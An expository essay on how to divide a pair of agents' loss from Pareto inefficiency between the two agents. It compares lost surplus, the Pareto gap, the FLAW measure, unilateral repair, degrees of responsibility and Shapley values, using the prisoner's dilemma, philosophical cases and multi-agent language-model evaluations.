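# Attributing a pair's distance from the Pareto frontier to individual agents

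## How a pair's loss is measured and why it has no obvious owner

Two agents, whether people, companies or software, sometimes reach an outcome that is worse for both than another they could have reached. For example, two firms might walk away from a contract that would have profited both, or two negotiating programs might settle on one trade when a different one would have suited each of them better. Economists call such an outcome Pareto-inefficient and can quantify the pair's loss. Attribution divides that loss between the two agents. Assigning an agent a share of the loss does not mean it is morally at fault.

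The loss is hard to divide between the two agents because the effect of each one's behaviour depended on what the other was doing at the time.

### A small game with a large loss

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first tried on two colleagues in 1950. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for an agent. The table lists agent 1's payoff first.

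| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Agent 1 gets more by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for agent 2, so two agents who each look after their own payoff end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a general form in which the four payoffs only have to be in this order (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0) and each agent only needs to know its own payoffs.

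An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in every situation. In a single round of this game, a policy is just a probability of cooperating. Over many rounds, it can also depend on earlier actions, as in "defect first, then copy the other agent's last action".

The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes from which no agent can gain without another losing. Mutual defection is not on it, since both agents would gain by moving to (3,3). Mutual cooperation is on it, and so are the two lopsided outcomes. At (0,5), agent 1 gets nothing, but any change that would help agent 1 would take something from agent 2. If the agents may also randomise, the frontier consists of the two straight lines from (0,5) to (3,3) and from (3,3) to (5,0). Mutual cooperation is on this frontier because 3 is more than 2.5, the average of 5 and 0. If the payoff for defecting alone were 7, a coin flip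 to decide who defects would give each agent 3.5 on average, and mutual cooperation would be inefficient.

The joint surplus of an outcome is the total the two agents gain over what they would get without a deal. This game has no option of walking away, so the no-deal payoffs can be set to zero; any other baseline would cancel out when one surplus is subtracted from another. Lost surplus, Δ, is the best achievable joint surplus minus the joint surplus the pair reached. Mutual cooperation gives the best joint surplus, 6, and mutual defection gives 2, so for a pair that defects, Δ = 6 − 2 = 4.

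The Pareto gap, written G, is the largest joint gain available without making either agent worse off. From (1,1), the pair can move to (3,3). Each agent gains 2, so G is 4.

The two measures differ at (0,5). The payoffs sum to 5 and the best sum is 6, so the lost surplus Δ is 1, but the Pareto gap G is 0 because the outcome is already on the frontier. At some other outcomes, both measures are positive but unequal. For example, if agent 2 always defects and agent 1 cooperates three times out of four, their expected payoffs are 0.25 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2, so Δ is 6 − 4.25 = 1.75. The best outcome that still gives agent 2 a payoff of 4 is (1.5, 4), so G is only 1.25. The pair can recover the remaining 0.5 only if agent 2 accepts less than 4.

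We need to consider both G and Δ because each can favour particular distributions of payoffs between the agents. Clyman (1995) showed in *Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations* that every measure of joint performance does this in at least some settings, which gives a negotiator judged by it a reason to act against its own interest. If both agents are defecting and agent 1 switches to cooperating, G falls from 4 to 0, a perfect score, but agent 1's payoff falls from 1 to 0. At the resulting outcome, (0,5), agent 2 would have to give up 2 points to bring Δ to zero.

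These sums also treat a point for agent 1 as worth as much as a point for agent 2. There is often no justification for this, because payoffs that represent only an agent's preferences, including its preferences among gambles, still represent the same preferences when multiplied by any positive number. Multiplying agent 1's payoffs by ten changes none of its choices, but the largest sum is now 50, at (50,0), and mutual cooperation, at (30,3), now has a lost surplus of 17.

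### A measure that needs no common scale

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) defines a measure that avoids this, the frontier-normalized loss in average welfare (FLAW). Each agent's payoffs are rescaled so that its lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The rescaled payoffs are then averaged across agents at each outcome. The FLAW of an outcome is the highest average available minus the average at that outcome.

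In the game above, both agents' payoffs range from 0 to 5 along the frontier, so rescaling divides them by 5. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a rescaled payoff of 3/5, and the average of 0.6 is the highest of any outcome. Mutual defection gives each agent 1/5, so its FLAW is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. At (0,5), the rescaled payoffs are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the FLAW is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

| Outcome | Lost surplus Δ | Pareto gap G | FLAW |
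|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 4) | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.175 |
| (0, 5) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

FLAW equals Δ divided by ten here because the two agents' payoffs have the same range. Multiplying agent 1's payoffs by ten changes the Δ column but not the FLAW column, so this ratio no longer holds.

Gonczarowski and Segev did not pick this formula for its convenience. They laid down six conditions that a measure of inefficiency ought to meet and proved that only FLAW meets them all, up to the choice of a unit:

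- If one outcome is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it must have the lower inefficiency (Pareto monotonicity).
- Renumbering the individuals must change nothing (anonymity).
- The inefficiency of a lottery must equal the expected inefficiency of its results (expected inefficiency).
- Removing some alternatives must not change the differences between those that remain, provided that each individual's best alternative and worst alternative on the frontier stay as good as they were (a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives).
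- Setting identical copies of a group side by side must leave those differences alone too (population-size stability).
- Every situation must contain some alternative with zero inefficiency (feasibility).

If any one of the six goes, other measures get in.

If we accept all this, we can compare FLAW values across games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language models play a prisoner's dilemma with lower stakes. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and when only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The FLAW of mutual defection in this game is one third. By this measure, mutual defection is 1.2 times as wasteful in the game with the payoff of 5.

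Gonczarowski and Segev grant that their conditions are open to debate, and the condition on lotteries is probably the easiest to dispute. If a coin flip decides between (0,5) and (5,0), each agent expects 2.5, yet the FLAW is 0.1, the same as when agent 1 is certain to get nothing. Someone who cares about fairness will find that odd. Gonczarowski and Segev answer that they set out to measure the overall loss, not how it is distributed among individuals.

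### The same number whoever defected

That answer also shows why the measure cannot identify which agent defected. At (0,5) agent 2 defected and agent 1 cooperated; at (5,0) the roles were reversed. In both cases lost surplus is 1, the Pareto gap is 0 and FLAW is 0.1. FLAW is the same in both because it is anonymous, meaning that its value does not change when the agents trade places.

Adding more detail about the agents' behaviour doesn't change the score if everyone's payoffs stay the same. Gonczarowski and Segev allow for such detail, since their main example of a set of alternatives is the set of all combinations of strategies in a game. But their conditions imply that two alternatives have the same inefficiency if everyone is indifferent between them. Suppose two agents defect in every round, whatever happens, and two others defect first and then copy each other. Both pairs produce an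 unbroken run of (1,1), and every measure in the table above gives them the same score. Yet a copying agent would have responded to cooperation by cooperating, while an unconditional defector would still have defected. That difference surely matters on any view of what each agent is responsible for.

The price of anarchy, a measure popular in computer science, is even further removed from the individual agent. It compares a game's worst equilibrium (an outcome from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice) with its best outcome. Here those values are 2 and 6, regardless of which agents are playing.

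Some of the loss is arguably due to the game itself. Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play four games of this general kind. Without further arrangements, average payoffs were about 7% of the way from the payoff when everyone defects to the payoff when everyone cooperates. When the same models could first agree on contracts, with payments that depended on what each player did, the figure was 80%. An attribution between two agents has to hold the rules fixed, so it will assign to the agents some losses that better rules would have prevented.

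### Why evaluators want a score for one agent anyway

Reporting only the pair's loss is of little practical use, because people build, choose and correct agents one at a time. A developer can retrain its own agent but not the other party's, and a customer buys one agent without knowing which others it will meet. Neither can act on a report that the pair lost 4.

Cecilia Elena Tilli's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, proposes that evaluators spend less effort on simulating whole scenarios and more on measuring properties of single agents, because the results could guide design and regulation. These properties include whether an agent looks for Pareto improvements on its own initiative, whether it keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off, and how easily others can exploit it. The programme needs evidence of how much of a property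 an agent has, and also evidence, such as attribution, of how that property affects what happens when agents meet.

Tilli is also sceptical of further prisoner's dilemmas, because the game is much simpler than real dealings, models have very likely met it in training, and an agent may cooperate out of strategic incompetence. The results of Tewolde and colleagues support that last worry. The 2025 models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, almost always defected when given only the bare game. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but its written reasoning sometimes identified the action that was better for it in every case, and it then randomised anyway to stay unpredictable. Its cooperation reduced the pair's loss but shouldn't be taken as evidence of a cooperative character.

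Some evaluators design the test so that it gives each agent its own score. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a contest in which 25 teams entered agents for simulated situations such as haggling, strikes and alliances. Every entry ran on the same language model, so the teams competed only on the code around it. The organisers placed each entry among background players they had built, sometimes as part of a small minority and sometimes as the majority. In their protocol, the score is the proportion of agents in the whole population that play jointly cooperative strategies, so they don't have to add up different agents' payoffs. This score is still collective, but Smith and colleagues can credit it to the entry under test because they control which other agents take part.

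### What an attribution has to add

A measure of a pair's loss takes a game and an outcome as inputs. To calculate a figure for one agent, an evaluator also has to supply a set of partners, a rule for combining effects and a reference policy.

An agent has no level of performance independent of its partners. Tewolde and colleagues state this as a general fact about games in which players' interests partly conflict, and their results give an example. On a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates, GPT-4o averaged −0.13 in the bare games against an even mix of the six models. The researchers then simulated a population in which the better-earning models gradually replace the rest. Against the resulting population, the same GPT-4o scored −0.34. Tilli makes the same point about properties in general, since an agent may show a property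 in one group and not in another. Evaluators can address the problem by running each agent against many partners, known as cross-play, but they still have to decide which partners to include and how many of each.

The effects of changing each agent separately can add up to more or less than the pair's loss, so the evaluator needs a combining rule to handle the difference. One such rule is the Shapley value, which averages each agent's effect over the possible orders of changing the agents.

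The reference policy is the policy an evaluator substitutes for an agent's own to ask what would have happened otherwise. In the mutual defection example, where the loss is 4, if the reference is "maximise your own payoff", both agents are already following it, so none of the loss is attributed to either. If the reference is "cooperate", both have departed from it equally. The payoffs don't determine which reference to use, and the sensible choice may depend on who is evaluating the agent. A developer might compare its agent with the best version it could have trained, while a customer might compare it with the next available product.

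## What would have happened if one agent had acted differently

One way to measure how much an agent contributed to a loss is to replace its policy, leave its partner unchanged, and see how much of the loss disappears. That amount is the agent's unilateral repair, written Δ1 for agent 1 and Δ2 for agent 2. In the simplest version, the replacement is the best policy available against that partner.

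Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define it for agents that share a single payoff, such as robots with a common task. If J(π1, π2) is the payoff the agents can expect when they follow policies π1 and π2, then

Δ1 = max J(π1′, π2) − J(π1, π2),

where the maximum is over every policy π1′ that agent 1 could have followed. Δ2 has the same form, with agent 2's policy varying instead. Neither figure can be negative, because an agent could always have kept the policy it had, and neither can exceed Δ, the pair's whole loss.

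A developer has good reason to like this score, because Δ1 falls by exactly as much as agent 1 improves. If agent 1 switches to a policy that does better with the same partner, J(π1, π2) rises and the maximum does not change. Triantafyllou and colleagues require only that a score never rise when an agent improves in this way, a condition they call performance monotonicity.

### Four games with the same loss

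Suppose each agent had one alternative to the action it took. The two agents share a payoff. They got 0 and could have got at most 10, so the loss is 10 in each of the games below. The games differ in the payoff when only one agent changes its action. The last column gives the interaction term, I = Δ − Δ1 − Δ2, which is the loss minus the gains from each agent changing its action alone.

| Game | Only agent 1 changes (Δ1) | Only agent 2 changes (Δ2) | Both change | I |
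|---|---|---|---|---|
| One can repair | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Either can repair | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Both must change | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | 6 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The loss is easy to attribute only in the first game. Agent 1 could have recovered the whole loss by acting differently, while agent 2 could have recovered none of it, so we attribute all of it to agent 1.

In the second game, either of two assistants might have been able to confirm a booking before a deadline, but each left it to the other. Confirming it would have recovered the pair's full loss of 10, so each assistant's repair is 10 and the two add up to 20. Each figure is correct for its agent, but their sum overstates the loss because once one assistant has confirmed the booking, the other has nothing left to repair.

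The third game is like two programs that exchange data in a slow format and would both have to switch to use a better one. Neither program gains anything by switching alone, so both repairs are zero and neither is assigned any of the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues report the same weakness in their experiments, where unilateral repair assigned very little in total when the agents needed to coordinate.

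They also study a method that prevents the double counting. It assigns as much of the loss as possible without giving any agent or group of agents more than that agent or group could have repaired alone. In the either-can game, this lowers the total to 10, but splits of 10 and 0 and of 5 and 5 both meet the conditions, so the evaluator needs another rule to choose a split. In the mixed game, the shares are 6 and 2, with 2 unassigned. When both must change, each agent's limit is zero, so the method assigns nothing, as before.

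### When each agent did the best it could

Philosophers have argued about such losses for decades, mostly in connection with act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act available to the agent would have had better consequences. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagined two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other. The numbers are the total value of the result.

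| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

When neither agent pushes, the value is 6. It would be 0 if Whiff alone pushed, so not pushing is Whiff's best option given what Poof does. The same is true of Poof. Both therefore do what act utilitarianism requires, yet the value is 4 less than if both pushed. They would also satisfy the theory if both pushed, which is why Regan calls it indeterminate.

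He considered the reply that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. He agreed that this is obvious in some sense, but denied that it follows from act utilitarianism, under which each agent should respond to what the other actually does. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, Whiff shouldn't either.

In Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. An evaluator could use this as a reference policy. If neither agent pushed its button, Whiff fell short of the policy if Poof was ready to co-operate, but not if Poof was going to leave its button alone regardless. The evaluator cannot tell which was true just from the fact that neither pushed.

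Derek Parfit thought that act utilitarianism needed no such repair. In *What We Together Do* (1988), he counts Poof's behaviour as part of the circumstances when we ask what Whiff should do, but not when we ask what the two of them should do. Each can therefore act rightly while the pair acts wrongly, much as people who are each weak can be strong together. Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, gives the group a larger role and argues that reasons for individuals and reasons for teams are both fundamental. On either view, the pair can fail in a way that is not the sum of two individual failures. The natural counterpart for attribution is to report the 4 as the pair's loss without dividing it between the agents.

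Parfit also made a distinction that unilateral repair does not show. He pictured better outcomes as higher ground, on which each agent can move in only one direction. The game in which both must change starts in a flat valley, where an agent that tries the alternative alone loses nothing, and the pair reaches 10 if its partner tries it too. Whiff and Poof are on a lower peak, where an agent that tries the alternative alone lowers the value from 6 to 0. All the unilateral repairs are zero in both games. But in the flat valley each agent passed up a chance of a better result that carried no risk, and Parfit held that it ought to take that chance if there is any prospect that the other will do the same. An evaluator could detect the missed chance by running the agent with other partners, since the alternative would do better with some of them and worse with none.

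On a lower peak, the right choice depends on what each agent can predict about the other. Parfit thought that two agents in Regan's case who know the payoffs would have no trouble, because the best outcome stands out and each can expect the other to aim for it. He gave a harder example in which two rescuers must choose the same one of three options without communicating. They save nine people if both choose the first option, ten if both choose the second or both choose the third, and nobody if their choices differ. The first option is the obvious one to coordinate on because the other two save the same number. Two rescuers who choose it save one person fewer than they could have, but it is hard to see what either did wrong.

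In Parfit's best-known example, two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. If one of them had held his fire, the victim would still have died, so each man's unilateral repair is zero. In 1984 Parfit argued that each man acted wrongly because of what they did together. Four years later he withdrew this and held that they acted wrongly together, that neither did so individually if we look only at the actual effects, and that the blame each man deserves depends on what he intended. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that the 1984 discussion was inconsistent about people who take part in a harm without making a difference to it.

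Parfit added that there is no fixed amount of blame to share out, since two murderers do not each deserve only half the blame. This warning is sensible for moral blame but has less force against dividing a measured loss, which is a fixed amount, although so far there is no reason an evaluator must divide all of it.

### Responsibility by degrees

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility that is above zero for each of Parfit's shooters. An agent's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's own choice made a difference. If no such changes exist, the degree is 0.

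Their example is an election. When a candidate wins 6–5, any one supporter could have changed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each supporter has degree 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter's switch could change the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter has degree 1/501.

In the game where both agents must change, the rule gives each agent 1/2, because its choice would become decisive after one other change, the partner's. In the game where either change is enough, each agent's choice is already decisive, so each has degree 1. Those degrees add up to 2, so the rule still counts that loss twice. Halpern notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that degrees of responsibility lie between 0 and 1 but do not behave like probabilities.

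The rule also applies only to events that either happened or didn't, while a loss can vary in size, so an evaluator has to choose a payoff threshold. In the mixed game, the payoff is 6 if only agent 1 changes and 2 if only agent 2 does. If the event is "the pair got less than 10", both agents had to change to prevent it, and each has degree 1/2. If it is "the pair got less than 5", agent 1 has degree 1 and agent 2 has 0. If it is "the pair got nothing", both have degree 1. By moving the threshold, an evaluator could make the agents tie or rank agent 1 first, but could not rank agent 2 first.

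Halving the loss when either agent could have repaired it would make the total right, but Regan argued against using equal shares to guide choices. He was replying to Peter Singer and others, who suggested that everyone who contributes to a benefit should get an equal share of the credit. Suppose sixty people are needed to produce a benefit worth 50, and anyone who stays out can produce 1 alone. Fifty-nine have joined and Jones is deciding. His share would be 50/60, which is less than 1, so he stays out and the group loses 50. Now suppose the benefit is worth 110 and ninety-nine people have already joined. His share would be 1.1, so he joins, but he adds nothing because sixty were enough, and he wastes the 1 he could have produced alone. A developer who trained an agent to maximise its equal share would risk teaching it both mistakes. An agent guided by unilateral repair would choose correctly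 in both cases, although the totals from that measure are wrong.

### When the agents want different things

So far the agents have shared a payoff, which means a change that helps the pair cannot hurt the agent that makes it, but in the prisoner's dilemma it can. If both agents defect, they get (1,1), and the lost surplus Δ and the Pareto gap G are both 4. If agent 1 alone switches to cooperation, the outcome is (0,5).

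| What the evaluator counts | Loss at (1,1) | Loss after agent 1 changes | Each agent's repair | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto gap | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Lost surplus | 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Lost surplus, if the replaced agent may not end up worse off | 4 | 4 (no permitted change helps) | 0 | 4 |

Either agent could have prevented the loss from mutual defection alone if the loss is measured by the Pareto gap, but both would have had to act differently under the rule in the last row. The choice of rule therefore determines which of the four patterns the game belongs to, before anyone looks at the agents' behavior.

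I would be wary of none of these rules in itself, but they suit different evaluators.

A company that runs both agents can move money between them afterwards, so it cares about the total and should count lost surplus. An agent that negotiates for a customer should not give up the customer's payoff to enlarge the total, and the last rule is the fairest to such an agent. The Pareto gap is the hardest to defend here, because it gives a perfect score to an agent that lets its partner take everything.

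When both agents defect, the last rule assigns zero to each, which means that neither could have escaped mutual defection alone without a sacrifice. The remedy therefore has to involve both agents or a change to the rules of the game, such as the contracts that raised payoffs so much in the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues.

The rule is also less lenient when agents meet repeatedly. Suppose a pair plays ten rounds and both agents defect every time, so each gets 10. The best joint total is 60, so the loss is 40. Each agent is either an unconditional defector or, as in the earlier example, a copier that starts by defecting. If agent 1 had cooperated throughout against a copier, it would have got 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other nine, for a total of 27. The copier would have got 5 in the first round and 3 in each of the others, for a total of 32. The joint total would have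 been 59 instead of 20, and agent 1 would have been better off too.

| Pair | Repair by agent 1 | Repair by agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconditional defectors | 0 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 39 | 39 |
| Agent 1 defects unconditionally, agent 2 copies | 39 | 0 |

All three pairs leave an identical record of twenty defections. Unilateral repair distinguishes them, but only if the evaluator holds the partner's policy fixed and lets the partner's actions change in response to the other agent's. If the evaluator holds the partner's logged actions fixed instead, every figure in the table becomes zero. Attribution in repeated interactions therefore requires the evaluator to rerun the partner or use a very good model of it.

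### Choosing the policy to put in its place

The best available policy is not the only possible reference. The next table compares several replacements for agent 1 in one round of mutual defection, using lost surplus as the measure. We assume that both agents get 0 if agent 1 walks away.

| Reference policy for agent 1 | Expected payoffs | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply for agent 1's own payoff | 1, 1 | 0 |
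| Best reply for the joint surplus | 0, 5 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | 0, 5 | 3 |
| A typical agent that cooperates half the time | 0.5, 3 | 1.5 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | −2 |

A best reply shows what the agent could have achieved with this partner, either for itself or for the pair, but it assumes knowledge of the partner that the agent may not have had. In an example from Parfit, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, with even odds, and a rescuer must close one of three floodgates. The first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B, the second does the reverse, and the third saves nine in either case. The third gate is clearly the right choice, but a best reply to the miners' actual location would have saved one more, so scoring against it would count one death against a rescuer who chose correctly.

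Chockler and Halpern account for limited knowledge with the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to have given what it knows. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten in which only one marksman has a live bullet and nobody knows which one. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. An evaluator can similarly account for limited knowledge in unilateral repair by choosing the replacement that does best on average over the partners the agent had reason to expect.

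Replacing an agent's policy with a fixed cooperative one tests whether the agent did less than a cooperator would have done. This needs no optimisation and treats every agent alike, but the result can be perverse. If "push" is the cooperative act for Whiff but Poof does not push, switching Whiff to "push" lowers the value by 6. Whiff's repair is then −6, which credits Whiff for not cooperating, because not pushing was better for the pair given what Poof did.

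Comparing an agent with a typical one shows how much better or worse the pair would have done with the typical agent in its place. The result depends on the population of agents used to define "typical". For example, an agent that defects half the time would look uncooperative among cooperators but generous among defectors.

Comparing an agent's action with doing nothing shows whether its involvement helped at all. In the table, agent 1's involvement left the pair 2 better off than no dealings would have, even though it defected. People seem to judge each other partly in this way. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that judgments of whether one person helped another depend on both the person's intention and the difference the action made. But this comparison fails when someone else would have stepped in. The forum post *Cooperative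 or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* gives the example of the Covid vaccine makers. If any one company had failed, the others would still have had vaccines, so each company's contribution looks like nothing, even though the vaccines were worth a great deal.

Any of these comparisons can also account for harm to the partner. *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics* (Pereira and Santos, 2019) describes a player who asks afterward whether another move would have given a higher payoff, with the other player's move held fixed. After mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, this player finds that defecting would have earned 5 instead of 3. The paper also describes a more sophisticated player who, for fear of retaliation, considers only moves that leave the other no worse off, and who therefore finds no better move than cooperating.

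### Self-interest as the baseline

*Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) bases its measure of cooperation on one of these references. The measure compares what an agent brought about with what a self-interested actor would have brought about in a similar situation, given how the other agents behave. The paper defines it for stochastic games, in which the agents' actions and chance together determine how the situation changes at each step.

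Once the other agents' behaviour is fixed, they are in effect part of the environment, and the game becomes a planning problem for a single agent, known as a Markov decision process. Standard methods can find the policy that best serves that agent's own interests, and this policy is the baseline. The evaluator also chooses a horizon, meaning how far ahead in time and how widely in space to count the effects.

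The ten-round game shows how this kind of comparison works when outcomes are measured by the joint total. A self-interested agent facing a copier would cooperate for nine rounds, so that the copier cooperates in return, and defect in the tenth, when the copier can no longer respond. The joint total is then 58, which is the baseline. An agent that always defects reaches only 20, which is 38 below the baseline, and also earns less for itself than the self-interested agent would. An agent that always cooperates reaches 59 and scores +1.

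Against an unconditional defector, the same always-defecting agent scores 0, because a self-interested actor would have defected too. An agent that always cooperates with that defector scores +30, although it earns nothing for itself. The score depends just as much on how many rounds the evaluator counts. If only one round counts, a self-interested actor would defect even against a copier, so the 38-point shortfall disappears.

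Barnett and colleagues applied their measure to a range of behaviours in social dilemmas and predator-prey environments. The measure is well suited to judging whether an agent is cooperative, because its baseline gives no credit for what the agent would have done out of selfishness anyway. It is less suited to dividing a loss between agents. Two unconditional defectors both score 0 even though the pair's loss is 40, and two agents' scores need not add up to any particular total.

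### Responsibility for what an agent could have prevented

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) extends the structural approach to groups and uses the Shapley value to divide blame among the members. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) does something similar for agents whose actions have uncertain results.

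Mu and Najib give the example of two self-driving cars approaching a junction in snow. If neither car stops, they crash. Car 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 when it brakes, and car 2 with probability 0.6. Suppose neither brakes, so a crash is certain. If both had braked, they would still have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib subtract this unavoidable risk and divide only the remaining 0.88 between the cars.

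An agent counts as responsible for an outcome if it belongs to a group whose strategies guaranteed that outcome but would not have done so without the agent's own strategy. Both cars meet this test, because a crash is certain only when both refuse to brake. To measure how much responsibility each car bears, Mu and Najib take every combination of cars, hold those cars to their actual strategies, and calculate the lowest crash probability the other cars could achieve.

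| Cars that keep their strategy of not braking | Lowest crash probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

If car 2 is doing its best to stop, car 1's refusal to brake raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. If car 2 is not braking either, car 1's refusal raises it from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. The average, 0.64, is car 1's degree of responsibility. For car 2 the increases are 0.08 and 0.4, which average 0.24. The two degrees add up to 0.88.

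Unilateral repair uses only the larger increase for each car. If car 1 alone had braked, the risk would have fallen by 0.8. If car 2 alone had braked, it would have fallen by 0.4. The two reductions add up to 1.2, which is more than the avoidable risk, because either car could have prevented many of the same crashes. Mu and Najib remove the overlap of 0.32 by subtracting half of it from each car's reduction.

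Car 1 receives the larger share, although both cars did exactly the same thing, because its brakes work better and it therefore had more power to prevent the crash. Mu and Najib intend this, and it matches the ordinary view that more is expected of those who can do more. If car 2's brakes never failed, its share would rise from 0.24 to 0.6 and car 1's would fall to 0.4. If car 2's brakes never worked, its share would be zero. This is awkward for anyone who scores products this way, because a manufacturer could clear its car of all responsibility by fitting useless brakes, unless the evaluator fixed the reference at what a properly built car could have done.

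## Dividing the loss with the Shapley value

Shapley values always add up to the pair's loss, while the two unilateral repair figures often don't, because an evaluator calculates them for one agent at a time. Lloyd Shapley introduced the values in 1953 as a way to share what a coalition earns. To divide a loss, an evaluator replaces the agents one after the other, assigns each agent the loss that disappears when it is replaced, and averages the results over both orders.

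Two agents can be replaced in only two orders. Replacing agent 1 first removes Δ1 of the loss, and then replacing agent 2 removes the rest.

| Order of replacement | Agent 1's part | Agent 2's part |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | Δ1 | Δ − Δ1 |
| Agent 2, then agent 1 | Δ − Δ2 | Δ2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | (Δ + Δ1 − Δ2)/2 | (Δ + Δ2 − Δ1)/2 |

Each row adds up to Δ. Since the interaction term I is Δ − Δ1 − Δ2, agent 1's share equals Δ1 + I/2, its own unilateral repair plus half of the interaction term. The shares that Mu and Najib gave the two cars in the snow follow the same formula, with I = −0.32.

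The calculation needs only four payoffs: the pair's actual payoff, the two payoffs with one agent replaced, and the payoff with both replaced. The number doubles with each additional agent, so a team of ten needs 1,024.

### Equal shares with opposite remedies

The formula gives these shares in the four games from the previous section, each with a loss of 10.

| Game | Δ1, Δ2 | I | Shapley shares |
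|---|---|---|---|
| One can repair | 10, 0 | 0 | 10, 0 |
| Either can repair | 10, 10 | −10 | 5, 5 |
| Both must change | 0, 0 | 10 | 5, 5 |
| Mixed | 6, 2 | 2 | 7, 3 |

In the mixed game, neither agent could have recovered the last 2 points alone, and the formula splits them equally.

The two games in the middle have the same shares but need different remedies. A developer can recover the whole loss from the unconfirmed booking by fixing either assistant, but must fix both programs to recover any of the loss from the slow data format. The developer could not tell from a report of "5 each" whether to fix one agent or both.

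The information disappears because agent 1's share minus agent 2's share is always Δ1 − Δ2. A reader who knows the loss and the shares can work out the difference between the two repairs, but not the size of either. An evaluator can fix this by reporting the interaction term next to the shares. A negative value means the agents could have substituted for each other, and a positive value means some of the loss needed a change from both.

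### What a good division should satisfy

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the Shapley value with four other methods for agents that share one reward. In their setting, the agents act at the same time at each step, and their actions, together with chance, determine the reward and the next situation. As before, J is the expected total reward. For any group S of agents, Δ_S is the most that the group could have added to J by changing its members' policies together while everyone else kept theirs. Agent i's share is β_i.

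They ask whether each method has the following properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole loss, so β1 + β2 = Δ.
- Validity: the shares add up to no more than the loss, so β1 + β2 ≤ Δ.
- Rationality: no group's shares add up to more than that group could have repaired. For two agents, β1 ≤ Δ1, β2 ≤ Δ2 and β1 + β2 ≤ Δ.
- Symmetry: agents that would add the same amount to every group get the same share. For two agents, β1 = β2 whenever Δ1 = Δ2.
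- Invariance: an agent that would add nothing to any group gets zero. For two agents, β1 = 0 whenever Δ1 = 0 and Δ2 = Δ.
- Performance monotonicity, as before: doing at least as well with the same partner never raises an agent's share. If J(π1′, π2) ≥ J(π1, π2), then β1′ ≤ β1.

Efficiency and rationality already conflict when both agents must change. Rationality limits each share to zero, while efficiency requires the shares to add up to 10.

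The Shapley value is efficient, valid, symmetric and invariant. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that it is the only efficient and symmetric method in which an agent's share depends only on what the agent adds to each group and never falls when those additions grow.

### The other methods

Two of the alternatives appeared in the previous section. "Marginal contribution" is the paper's name for unilateral repair, and "max-efficient rationality" is the method that assigns as much of the loss as rationality allows.

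The Banzhaf index comes from the study of voting power. It averages what an agent adds to every possible group of the other agents, with equal weight on each group. With two agents, the only groups are the partner alone and the empty group, so the index equals the Shapley value. With three agents, the two measures can differ. Suppose that changing any two of the three agents recovers a loss of 10, while changing only one recovers nothing. An agent then adds 10 when exactly one of the others has already changed, which happens in two of the four possible groups. Its Banzhaf index is therefore 5, and the three indices add up to 15, whereas the Shapley value gives each agent 3.33.

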